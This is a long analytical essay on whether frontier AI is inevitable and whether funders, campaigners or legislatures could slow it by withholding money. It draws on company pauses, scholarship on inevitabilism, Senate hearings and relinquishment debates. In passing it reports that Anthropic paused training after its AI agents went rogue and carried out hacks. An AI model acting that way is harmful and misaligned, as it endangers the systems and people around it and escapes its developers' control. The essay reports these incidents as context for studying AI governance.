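OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei's September essay. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company also chose in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

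Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after its models caused incidents, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary.

These pauses count against the strictest version of the replacement argument, in which building is always the best choice. Two fierce competitors each stopped some work without a binding agreement, and Alberto still ranked them first afterwards. But the pauses lasted weeks and came just after both companies had seen their own systems misbehave, so they are weak evidence about whether either company would accept a year's delay.

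On 30 November Amodei published a second part of his essay. Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining (the text-prediction stage) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. It would use the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour follows its developers' intentions) and to protect its parameters from theft. Smaller research runs continued. The company was also trying out a rule to wait 14 days after training a record-setting model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wanted a law requiring all frontier developers to wait about 60 to 90 days after a large advance, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

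Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin, and that the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

The evaluators had also received less than the September essay promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the access Anthropic and OpenAI have given them but says it is less than an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. So the first of Amodei's three steps was partly in place by December. Amodei was still asking Congress for the law that would bind his American rivals and calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

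### Whether "someone else will do it" is an excuse

Even if a rival would take over the work, it may still be wrong for a person to do it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs a job, could get one at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the post. If only results matter, George should accept, because he would push the research less hard. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's particular responsibility for his own actions.

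Anthropic's "calculated bet" resembles the argument for accepting the job. It succeeds on its own terms only if the company builds more carefully than its replacement would and does not make everyone else build faster. George could not use this defence if he worked as hard as the zealot. Amodei says that Anthropic's example spreads good practice, because companies become more interested in a safety measure when recruits who turned them down say it was why they chose Anthropic. Zvi accepts this but objects that Anthropic also spurs its rivals to race towards more powerful AI. The defence depends on which effect is larger, and that is hard to tell.

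The excuse also weakens when several people use it. Suppose only five companies could build a dangerous system, each on its own. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would change nothing, yet if all five withdrew, nobody would build it. Being replaceable may excuse a company for not stopping alone, but it also gives the company a strong reason to seek an agreement with the other four and keep it. A company that says it cannot stop because of its rivals, but makes no effort to reach such an agreement, is not taking its own argument seriously.

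An investor can use the same excuse, that someone else would have bought the shares. This may well be true when a share sale is popular. But the other buyer might have paid less or bought later, and an investor who knows that delay matters cannot ignore those differences.

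## The view that inevitability is a political claim

Mechanize's founders and Amodei both offer inevitability as a prediction. Some scholars of technology are less interested in whether the prediction is correct than in what happens when powerful people make it in public. They think an executive who calls a technology inevitable discourages objections and makes money easier to raise, which helps make the prediction come true. If these scholars are right, funders may have more choice than they have been led to believe.

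### Two mergers that executives called inevitable

Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, examined how American executives defended two huge deals during the internet boom. They collected nearly 250 news articles from 1998 to 2002, along with speeches and press releases, and arranged them by date to reconstruct what the public had heard. In one deal, Qwest, a five-year-old internet company, bought US West, a regional telephone company with 25 million customers. In the other, the internet provider AOL bought the media group Time Warner.

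Both deals had serious critics. Analysts thought Qwest and US West had incompatible technologies and cultures, and opponents of the AOL deal feared a loss of competition. The executives replied by pointing to advances in technology. A Qwest trustee said of fibre optics, "We can't do anything to change it", and concluded that the company might as well take advantage. Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said that any big global company was "inevitably going to be joining or buying companies". AOL and Time Warner's leaders argued that televisions, computers and telephones were already converging, so their merger merely followed the trend.

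Leonardi and Jackson call the result "discursive closure", a term from the communication scholar Stanley Deetz for ways of talking that suppress a disagreement without settling it. Talk of inevitability makes a business decision look like a natural event and turns attention away from who will gain and who will lose, since there seems little point in discussing whether something is fair if it will happen regardless. Leonardi and Jackson noticed that the executives in the AOL case said the technologies would converge whatever anyone did, but also said that convergence needed their merger.

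Shortly after the new Qwest's first anniversary, the company reported a loss of $3.3 billion, the largest quarterly loss on record for a Colorado company. By the end of 2001 it had cut nearly 12,800 jobs, Leonardi and Jackson (2009) report in *Technological Grounding*. Yet Nacchio had been right that the internet would transform telecommunications. His mistake was to treat that prediction as a reason for one particular purchase. An investor in AI could make the same mistake by assuming that, because AI will change the whole economy, a given company should have another $10 billion for data centres.

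In *Indeterminacy and the Discourse of Inevitability in International Technology Management*, Leonardi (2008) extended the argument to multinational companies. He argued that deterministic talk makes the relationship between technology and culture look settled when it is open, and that such talk can serve powerful people at the expense of others.

The two mergers are weak evidence that calling something inevitable changes outcomes, because both went ahead and the executives used similar language in both. A better test would compare them with mergers that executives defended in other ways, and with mergers that executives called inevitable but that fell through. Perhaps shareholders approved the deals because internet shares were soaring, and would have approved them without this language.

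### Zuboff on "inevitabilism"

Shoshana Zuboff, an American scholar of business and technology, uses the word "inevitabilism" for the belief that the digital future has only one possible form. She writes about what she calls surveillance capitalism, in which companies collect data about people's behaviour and use it to predict and influence what they do. Smith School of Business' *Don't Buy What Surveillance Capitalism Is Selling* quotes her describing the language of inevitability as "designed to render us helpless and passive".

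Zuboff's main point is that people confuse a technology with one way of making money from it. In an article for New Labor Forum, she wrote that it is easy to imagine digital technology without surveillance capitalism, but impossible to imagine the reverse. The LPE Project's *Reclaiming the Right to Future Tense* mentions one of her examples, a "smart home" project from 2000 called Aware Home. Its designers wanted residents to own the data from the sensors in their homes. Companies later sold household devices that sent such data back to the seller. Similar sensors could serve either arrangement, so the sensors alone cannot explain why the commercial one won.

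The same distinction applies to AI. Someone can accept that computers will become much more capable without accepting that companies must use them to replace workers or let them act unsupervised. This argument concerns the form the technology takes and leaves open whether anyone could prevent or delay AI.

It is hard to know whether the language is "designed" to do anything. Many people in the AI industry seem to believe sincerely that nobody can stop the technology, and some find that frightening. A sincere claim can discourage opposition just as effectively as a cynical one, so Zuboff's argument does not really depend on the language being designed for that purpose.

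Her own account also has deterministic elements. A review published by the London School of Economics, LSE (2019), finds a tension between her opposition to determinism and her theory of history. In the New Labor Forum article she says that surveillance capitalism is not inevitable, but also that "economic imperatives" compel it and that it has "laws of motion". Both statements can be true if companies first choose a business model freely and then find that abandoning it would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Withholding money would then work best before the model has spread.

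### How the claim could make itself true

Robert Merton, who studied simultaneous discovery, also coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", in 1948. He gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money. With AI, the belief would attract money where the rumour drove it away. The arguments of Leonardi, Zuboff and other critics suggest a process with four steps:

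1. Stopping leaves the agenda. Officials who think that nobody can stop AI have no reason to ask how one might stop it, and anyone who raises the question looks naive.
2. The choice becomes how fast to go and who should lead. People can still disagree fiercely, for example about whether a cautious company or a careless one should be ahead, but every option on the table involves building the machines.
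3. Spending looks like prudence. A government that pays for data centres seems to be preparing for the future, and one that declines seems to be falling behind. The same applies to a pension fund deciding whether to buy shares.
4. Responsibility moves from people to the technology. If AI was coming anyway, nobody in particular decided to build it, and it seems unfair to blame anyone for the results.

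The money then pays for more capable machines, and people take the machines as proof that the prediction was right.

Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher of technology, examined the last step closely in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), a reply to philosophers who foresaw a "responsibility gap". Andreas Matthias had argued that when a machine changes its own rules as it operates, nobody has enough control over its actions to take responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons. He concluded that it would not be justified to hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible, and he took this as a reason not to use such weapons.

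Johnson answered that a gap could arise only if people decided to deploy a machine that nobody could understand or control, and then also accepted that nobody should answer for what it did. They could make the first decision without making the second. Under strict liability, the law already holds some people liable for harm they could not have prevented, and legislators could apply this rule to autonomous machines.

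She also pointed out that when people predict that something will become technically feasible, they often forget that researchers have to keep working on it, which usually means that "funders must continue to support the research". Predictions affect that support, because a vision of the future that people find desirable or inevitable attracts investment and research. It can also distract people from building other things. Johnson worried that talk of an unavoidable responsibility gap would distract engineers from designing machines that people could answer for.

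Johnson cited a 2012 US Department of Defense publication as a sign that research could go another way. It suggested that military technology would focus less on the autonomy of robots and more on supporting human decisions. The example has since become a poor guide to the wider field, because AI companies have built highly autonomous software. Johnson allowed for this, writing that more autonomous machines might well come, but that people would have chosen them. Her claim is hard to deny but also hard to test, because one can say of anything people build that they could have chosen differently. Luke Drago's complaint that nothing could count against the Mechanize founders' thesis has some force here too.

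Her argument about liability is easier to apply. If courts make developers pay for damage their machines cause, investors have to allow for that cost, and the riskiest projects become harder to fund. A developer who persuades people that nobody is to blame avoids the cost.

### When belief changes the race

The self-fulfilling argument also applies to competition between developers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this idea to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge asserted that runaway technological progress was coming and that the technical route to it was "not important". Ten years later he supported this prediction by arguing that superhuman machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough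 powerful competitors have come to believe it is.

They do not test this conceptual argument, but the game with two developers shows when it would hold. In the version where building alone is dangerous, restraint was worth 3*p* to developer A and building was worth 1 + *p*, where *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Suppose A puts that chance at 60%. Restraint is then worth 1.8 and building 1.6, so A holds back. Now B's chief executive gives a speech saying that nobody can stop AI, and A's estimate falls to 40%. Restraint is then worth 1.2 and building 1.4, so A builds. B sees this and builds too, which makes the speech look correct even though it led A to build.

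In the version where winning is safe, the speech makes no difference, because building was already A's better choice at every value of *p*. So the claim can be self-fulfilling only among developers who would prefer that everyone hold back but doubt that the others will. Amodei's call for a slower pace, and the agreement of several rivals, suggest that some developers may be in that position.

Fisher and Severini also suspect that belief in AGI has influenced the forecasts that people cite as independent support for it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used surveys of experts to argue that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys, and only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied. People who already took the idea seriously were probably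 more likely to be asked and more likely to answer. This is a fair criticism, though enthusiasts can still forecast accurately.

### Six hearings in the US Senate

The most detailed evidence about legislators comes from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). Leach studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages in which speakers expressed a general view of AI, most of them about three lines long, and grouped them by theme. Three themes stood out: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies must lead because they build American values into the technology.

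Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and in one place puts the figure at ten out of sixteen. But her appendix lists 21 witnesses, the same total she gives elsewhere, and its labels show a more mixed group.

| Leach's label for the witness | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
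| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
| Media companies and trade groups | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

The industry has a clear majority of the witnesses, 13 of 21, only if one includes people with mixed or past affiliations, and some of those people came to criticise the industry. But all the passages that Leach quotes on inevitability come from the first three hearings, where the industry was better represented. Five of the nine witnesses at those hearings worked only in the industry, and two more had both industry and academic ties.

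William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He said that anyone could read the published algorithms and send AI software around the world at the press of a button. That is true of software that already exists, but anyone training the next frontier model would very likely have to buy chips from Nvidia.

Senator Cory Booker used the same image, saying there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Leach presents such remarks as views that senators took up from industry representatives. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked up the phrase, which is a common one, from Dally's testimony.

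Leach finds the idea that AI is inevitable in a choice OpenAI's Sam Altman described to the senators, though Altman did not say so outright. A company could give people and institutions time to learn to deal with the technology, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Altman did not mention the option of not building the system. This is probably the clearest example in the hearings of how stopping can drop out of the discussion without anyone arguing against it.

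At the second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said of the proposal to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to the Gold Rush, with everybody trying to reach the gold and few law enforcers to stop them. Leach argues that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to treat a slowdown as impossible, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

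Her quotations also allow another reading, in which Blumenthal doubted a pause but supported regulation. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Blumenthal had heard the idea from its supporters and still rejected it. But his comparison was also a complaint about the lack of rules, and later that year he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for advanced AI.

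Blumenthal correctly forecast that the industry would not pause. But unlike a journalist making the same forecast, a senator has some power to bring about a pause, so Blumenthal was partly predicting what he and his colleagues would do.

Leach sees a contradiction in the industry representatives' testimony to the senators that AI was unstoppable, but also that it needed very light rules because stricter ones could hold up innovation. The two claims are compatible if a witness thinks that somebody will build AI whatever Congress does, but that Congress can affect which country leads. Dally spoke of preserving the American lead, and Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia, warned the senators against copying China's state-driven approach. Anyone who argues this way accepts that a legislature may be unable to stop AI worldwide but can slow the companies under its authority.

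Leach illustrates her themes with quotations but does not count how often each theme came up. Her study therefore shows that senators and executives expressed similar views about inevitability, but not how common those views were.

### Executives and national strategies

Outside the hearings, AI executives vary widely in how they talk about technology. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that leading figures in the industry published between 2017 and 2025, comparing how many sentences in each expressed or challenged an excessive trust in technology. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the views became more polarised and on the whole more enthusiastic. The most common enthusiastic story combined promises of utopia with claims that progress was inevitable. Many texts also mentioned risks, but mainly to introduce more technology as the remedy.

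Governments have used the language too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force, and said its uncertain future called for state leadership and intervention. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this produces a "lock-in", in which a government needs a return on what it has invested and has to keep the promises it has made. An official who wants to cancel the second stage of a computing centre, for instance, must explain why the country paid for the first.

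The four governments agreed that AI was coming but had different cultural, political and economic visions of it. According to Bareis and Katzenbach, these visions led to distinct paths of development. This is a problem for the view that AI is inevitable in the sense that nobody can change its form.

Officials can ask for money without using the word "inevitable". In March 2020 a US government commission on AI and national security, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended that the government pay for a national AI research infrastructure and described this as "democratizing" access to AI research. Leach draws on the AI critic Meredith Whittaker, who objected that the plan would direct public money towards research that suited the industry. The commission appealed to fairness, while President Trump appealed to victory when he refused to slow AI down in 2026. Both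 arguments rest on the assumption that more AI is coming and differ only on who should benefit, which fits the second step of the process above. But fairness and national rivalry could persuade people to spend money even if they thought AI could be stopped, so refuting the inevitability claim might not change their minds.

Critics of inevitability sometimes attribute the belief to people who don't hold it. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos and say that each of the movements behind them treats the path of technology as predetermined. The manifestos were by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is mainly concerned about present harms to marginalised people. But MIRI calls for an international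 effort to halt or strictly regulate AI, and DAIR says that people may refuse harmful systems altogether. MIRI thinks disaster is very likely if somebody builds superhuman AI, which is different from thinking that somebody must build it. People who expect such a disaster have the strongest reason to reject the claim that building it is inevitable.

### Whether the language causes the spending

These studies show that people who commit money to AI, or decline to restrain it, often call it inevitable. There are at least three possible explanations. The claim that AI is inevitable may persuade them. They may want to spend the money for other reasons, such as jobs or military strength, and adopt the claim afterwards because it sounds good. Or AI may have improved so visibly that people became both more confident about it and more willing to fund it.

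Pérez-Urbina's dates fit the last explanation fairly well, because the executives' enthusiasm rose after the release of a product that impressed many people. He does not claim to know how the texts affected their readers, and says that finding out would take a different kind of research. The national strategies that Bareis and Katzenbach studied came before ChatGPT and most of the present spending, so their language could have influenced what governments paid for later, though the order of events alone cannot show that it did.

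An experiment could separate the explanations, at least for the general public. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a description of AI either with or without the claim that it will arrive whatever anyone does. They would then ask both groups about a pause, stricter rules and public spending on data centres. The result is hard to predict, because people who think AI is coming anyway might give up on a pause but want stricter rules. Blumenthal took roughly this position. If many people react as he did, the claim would weaken support for stopping AI and strengthen support for regulating it.

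Evidence from finance suggests that talk about technology can move a lot of money. The geographer Nigel Thrift argues in *‘It’s the romance, not the finance, that makes the business worth pursuing’* that the "new economy" of the 1990s was a rhetorical fabrication that the financial sector used to create a bubble. In his account, people changed their behaviour to fit the story, so for a time it seemed accurate. Critics say something similar about AI. But the process has a weakness, because the money left when investors stopped believing. A self-fulfilling prophecy about AI would have to last until developers had built the machines, after which a loss of faith among investors might not matter much.

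An executive who benefits from a claim may still be right. Critics have interests too, since an organisation that campaigns to stop AI will find it easier to raise money if donors think AI can be stopped. A speaker's interest is a reason to look for evidence from someone else, and to check which of the four meanings of "inevitable" the evidence supports. Dally's published algorithms, for example, are good evidence that people will go on using the AI they already have, but they are little help to a legislature deciding whether to pay for the next data centre.

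## The case for withholding money, and the case that it would fail

Someone who thinks that funders are free to refuse money for AI may still doubt that refusing would achieve anything. The case for withholding money rests on five premises:

1. Building autonomous machines takes very large sums.
2. Only a few sources can supply them.
3. Campaigners can persuade those sources to refuse, or lawmakers can bind them.
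4. Nobody else would fill the gap.
5. The time gained would be worth its cost.

The case for withholding money needs all five conditions to hold. If the machines were cheap, a small group could pay for them out of its savings. If the work were expensive but millions of people funded it, campaigners could never reach enough of them. Having only a few large funders doesn't help if none will listen and no legislature will bind them. Even if they all refused, a substitute funder might keep the work on schedule. And a long delay could still be a mistake if it caused more deaths than it prevented.

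Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole case only about a 33% chance. But the premises are probably linked, since a small group of funders is easier to persuade and harder to replace. Each premise can also be partly true. If funders withdraw $60 billion of the $100 billion that developers planned to spend in a year, and newcomers replace $45 billion of it, developers still have 15% less than they planned. A campaign could therefore fall well short of its aim and still cause some delay.

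### Joy's relinquishment

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early case for giving up dangerous technologies in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for Wired (2000). He worried that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms) might all produce things that copy themselves. He thought defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

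Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made alone and without preconditions. He argued that the weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but that rogue states or terrorists could then have duplicated them easily. Training a frontier model is likewise expensive, while a thief can copy its parameters for almost nothing. This suggests that refusing to pay does the most good before the first dangerous system exists. The precedent is less encouraging about rivals, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept making them.

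Joy also noticed that the physicists who built the atomic bomb started out of fear of a German bomb but carried on after Germany's defeat. He suspected that momentum kept them going, since the first test was close. If so, funders who wait until a project is nearly finished will find it harder to stop.

Joy, though, proposed treaties, inspections and a code of ethics for scientists rather than cutting off money. Scientists would need the courage to report violations. He doubted that anyone could take back a dangerous idea, because ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining. But frontier models need chips, which are much more like uranium in this respect.

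### Why campaigners mostly ask for laws

The physicist Anthony Aguirre also prefers law. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), he lists technologies that people could have pursued but gave up or never developed, including human cloning, changes to the genes that children inherit, and advanced biological weapons. For AI, he proposes fixed limits on the compute used to train a model and on how fast the model may run. Governments would set the limits nationally and internationally, and security features in the hardware would help verify compliance.

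A legal limit on compute has an advantage over a boycott because it applies to every developer in the country, whoever funds them, while an investor who refuses to fund AI binds nobody else. But a single pension fund can refuse immediately, without waiting for a treaty.

Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, wants Britain to lead negotiations for an international moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), he points out that 98% of the world's nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also complains that nations are competing desperately for investment from AI companies. This is a problem for anyone who hopes legislatures will cut off the money, since many of them are trying to attract it. Max Tegmark, by contrast, addressed funders directly in his late appeal to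 Anthropic's would-be investors.

The British cosmologist Martin Rees supports the case for withholding money less clearly than his titles suggest. *Our final hour* (2003) has a chapter called "Slowing science down?", but Turney (2003), reviewing the book in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, found few remedies in it beyond narrowing the gap between rich and poor and tolerating much more surveillance. In *Science may be 'running out of control'* (2006), Rees wrote that people should consciously avoid many applications of science, but he doubted that governments could enforce even a worldwide ban. He also wrote that the idea that whatever is possible will be done somewhere is dangerous, whether true or false, because it discourages people from trying to make the future safer. In a later Los Angeles Review of Books interview, *In a Universe which Keeps Bifurcating*, he worried that the idea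 was true.

His reason bears on how many funders there are. In the 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. According to Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, they all complied, as far as anyone can tell. Rees points out that only a limited number of groups worked in the field then, whereas laboratories all over the world now have the equipment and are under strong commercial pressure. Frontier AI has few leading developers, as the field did in the 1970s, but they are under commercial pressure like today's biology laboratories.

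In Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018), Rees says that after scientists in Wisconsin showed how to make influenza both more virulent and easier to transmit, the US government stopped funding such research for a few years. Public funders could do the same with AI grants, but that would not affect a company that pays for its own research.

### Shame and lost profits

Campaigners could try to shame private funders out of investing in AI. Some investors already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling, and they might avoid AI too if enough people came to think it was evil. The stigma could spread to companies that own or supply an AI laboratory, and shareholders might press a large company to get rid of its AI division. Stigma also spreads across borders more easily than a law. But it needs broad moral agreement, and it would have much less effect on investors who do not care about their reputations.

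Investors also leave when they stop expecting a profit. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that AI companies probably have to keep releasing products to convince investors that the next round of spending will pay off. If they are right, a union that keeps AI out of workplaces could reduce funding without persuading any investor that AI is dangerous.

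Sterri and Skjelbred want workers who lose their jobs to AI to campaign for an international ban on frontier research. They think banning only the use of AI would be too weak, because patient investors could keep funding research until the ban ended. So a restriction may do little to discourage investors if they expect it to be brief.

### Kurzweil's answer

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped alert Joy to the dangers, agreed that they were real but objected to giving up whole fields. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) asks whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that researchers are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. He also thought that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for competing companies and nations.

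This is a serious loss, and people who favour delay should count it. Suppose that delaying AI by a year holds up treatments that would have saved 100,000 lives, and that AI could cause a disaster that would kill all eight billion people. A delay that lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in 80,000 would save more lives than it loses, on average. A delay that raises the chance by one in 80,000, perhaps by letting a careless developer take the lead, would lose another 100,000 lives on average. Nobody can estimate risks that finely. Still, although the lost treatments decide the question for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, the effect of a delay on the danger matters more for anyone who takes the possibility of such a disaster seriously.

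Kurzweil also questioned whether relinquishment could work at all. He described nanotechnology as the result of a long trend towards smaller devices. Many separate projects were pursuing that trend for different purposes, so there was no central project that could be shut down. If responsible researchers gave up the field, he expected others to continue underground, where terrorists might end up with a monopoly on deadly knowledge. The philosopher Max More was harsher in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*. He asked how Joy meant to stop every company, government and hidden group in the world, when governments had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect.

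These objections are strongest against technologies that a small laboratory can develop. A hundred thousand chips and their power supply are hard to hide, and terrorists could not easily pay for them. But a government could pay for them and build in secret without needing a profit. So for AI, the more worrying version of Kurzweil's argument is that private investors withdraw and armed forces take their place.

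The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose the right technologies to give up. He argued in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted them to judge inventions in advance. This is a good reason for modesty, but funders cannot avoid such judgements, because paying for a technology also means guessing at its consequences. Rees observed in 2006 that people could do far more research than anyone wants or can afford, so somebody always decides what to leave out.

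### Cuts that fall on the wrong research

A legislature that wants to slow AI can most easily cut the money it already controls, but doing so may not slow AI much. Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos* reports that private money pays for vast amounts of development research in the United States, while the federal government provides about 40% of the funding for basic research. A general cut in public science funding would therefore hurt universities much more than the companies that train frontier models.

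Suppose companies in one country spend $95 billion a year on AI, including $2 billion on safety, while the government spends $5 billion, including $1 billion on safety. If the legislature ends all government spending on AI, total spending falls by 5%, but spending on safety falls by a third. The public also loses researchers who can check the companies' claims without working for those companies.

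Private boycotts have a similar problem. Investors who worry about safety are the most likely to join, so a partial boycott could leave developers with less cautious owners. A company short of cash may also cut its safety team before it cuts the products that bring in revenue.

A legislature could exempt safety research from the cut. But Sterri and Skjelbred warn that if workers forced a halt lasting decades, they might distrust alignment research too, fearing it would lead to machines that take their jobs. The two also consider a better outcome, in which labour movements learn to tell alignment research from research that makes AI more capable, and alignment improves while development of the most capable systems remains halted.

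### Redirecting the money

Many people in this debate would accept something between full funding and none. Kurzweil himself supported "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, he approved of a proposed guideline that would stop nanotechnologists from building devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment, but allow the rest of their work. An AI funder could similarly refuse to fund systems that copy themselves and still fund other AI research.

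Nick Bostrom's version is differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Sundaram explains it with Bostrom's image of inventions as balls that people draw from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (not catastrophic), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Bostrom suggests delaying inventions that look like black balls, or steering the people who work on them towards something else. Sundaram thinks funders, universities and professional bodies already steer science in many ways, so a government need not do all the steering through regulation.

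If Aguirre is right that people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI that they can understand and control, redirecting money would also answer much of Kurzweil's complaint about lost cures. Redirection also has an advantage if other funders replace the withdrawn money, because a plain cut would then achieve nothing, while moving the money to safety research would at least pay for that research.

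But research that makes AI safer can also make it more capable or easier to sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed this method partly to align models with human wishes. Sterri and Skjelbred note that such methods have arguably been crucial in making AI useful enough to succeed commercially, and commercial success attracts more investment.

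Money given for one purpose can also free up money for another. If a donor pays $10 million for safety work that a company would have done anyway, the company has $10 million more to spend on training. Donors can reduce this effect by paying for work that developers have little reason to fund, such as independent tests that might embarrass them. Even then, the developers may use the results to improve their products.

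Sterri and Skjelbred discuss a more unsettling objection from the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argue that safety research may prevent the small accidents that would have persuaded the public to support a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for a political aim that may never succeed. They also point out that the most dangerous systems might give no warning.

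Funders may also misjudge which research will be useful. Physics Today's *We must not limit the scope of scientific research* (2008) reports that David King, a former British science adviser, suggested cutting space research and basic physics to concentrate on urgent problems such as climate change, and that Rees replied this would not solve those problems any sooner. He thought that practical technology depends on basic research. A funder who pays only for AI with an obvious safe use could likewise miss the basic work that would explain why models misbehave.

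### Evidence that would decide the premises

Anyone can check the premises about cost and funders against company accounts. It is harder to predict whether a substitute would appear, because that depends on how people behave after a cut, and past cuts are only a rough guide. Whether the delay is worthwhile also depends on how much weight people give to a disaster that may never happen.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
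|---|---|---|
| The work needs very large sums | The cost of training and running frontier models keeps rising | A small group matches a frontier model cheaply |
| Few sources can supply them | A handful of companies and lenders provide most of the new money | Payments from many customers cover the costs |
| Somebody can persuade or bind them | Funders who refused on principle stayed out when profits rose | Funders returned once prices recovered, or moved the money abroad |
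| Nobody else would fill the gap | Total spending stayed low after earlier withdrawals | Companies or armed forces soon replaced the lost money |
| The time would be worth its cost | Safety research made real progress during a delay | Safety research stalled, or developers quickly caught up afterwards |

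## What it takes to build autonomous machines

How much money it takes to build autonomous machines depends on whether a firm wants to build something more capable than anyone has built before, reproduce what a competitor built last year, or run a model that somebody has already released. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the costs of AI from sources such as company accounts and chip sales. But a small firm can download a model that is only months behind the best ones and run it on rented chips.

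### Chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with adjacent stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model's parameters. Advanced packaging connects them closely enough for data to reach the logic dies without leaving them idle.

Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A developer that falls out with one chip designer can turn to another, but there is less choice further back in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the logic dies for these chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

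Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that memory accounted for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Memory and packaging, not logic dies, also limited how many AI chips the industry could produce in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reported in November 2026 that both were still in short supply, along with power equipment. It expects the shortages to last for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

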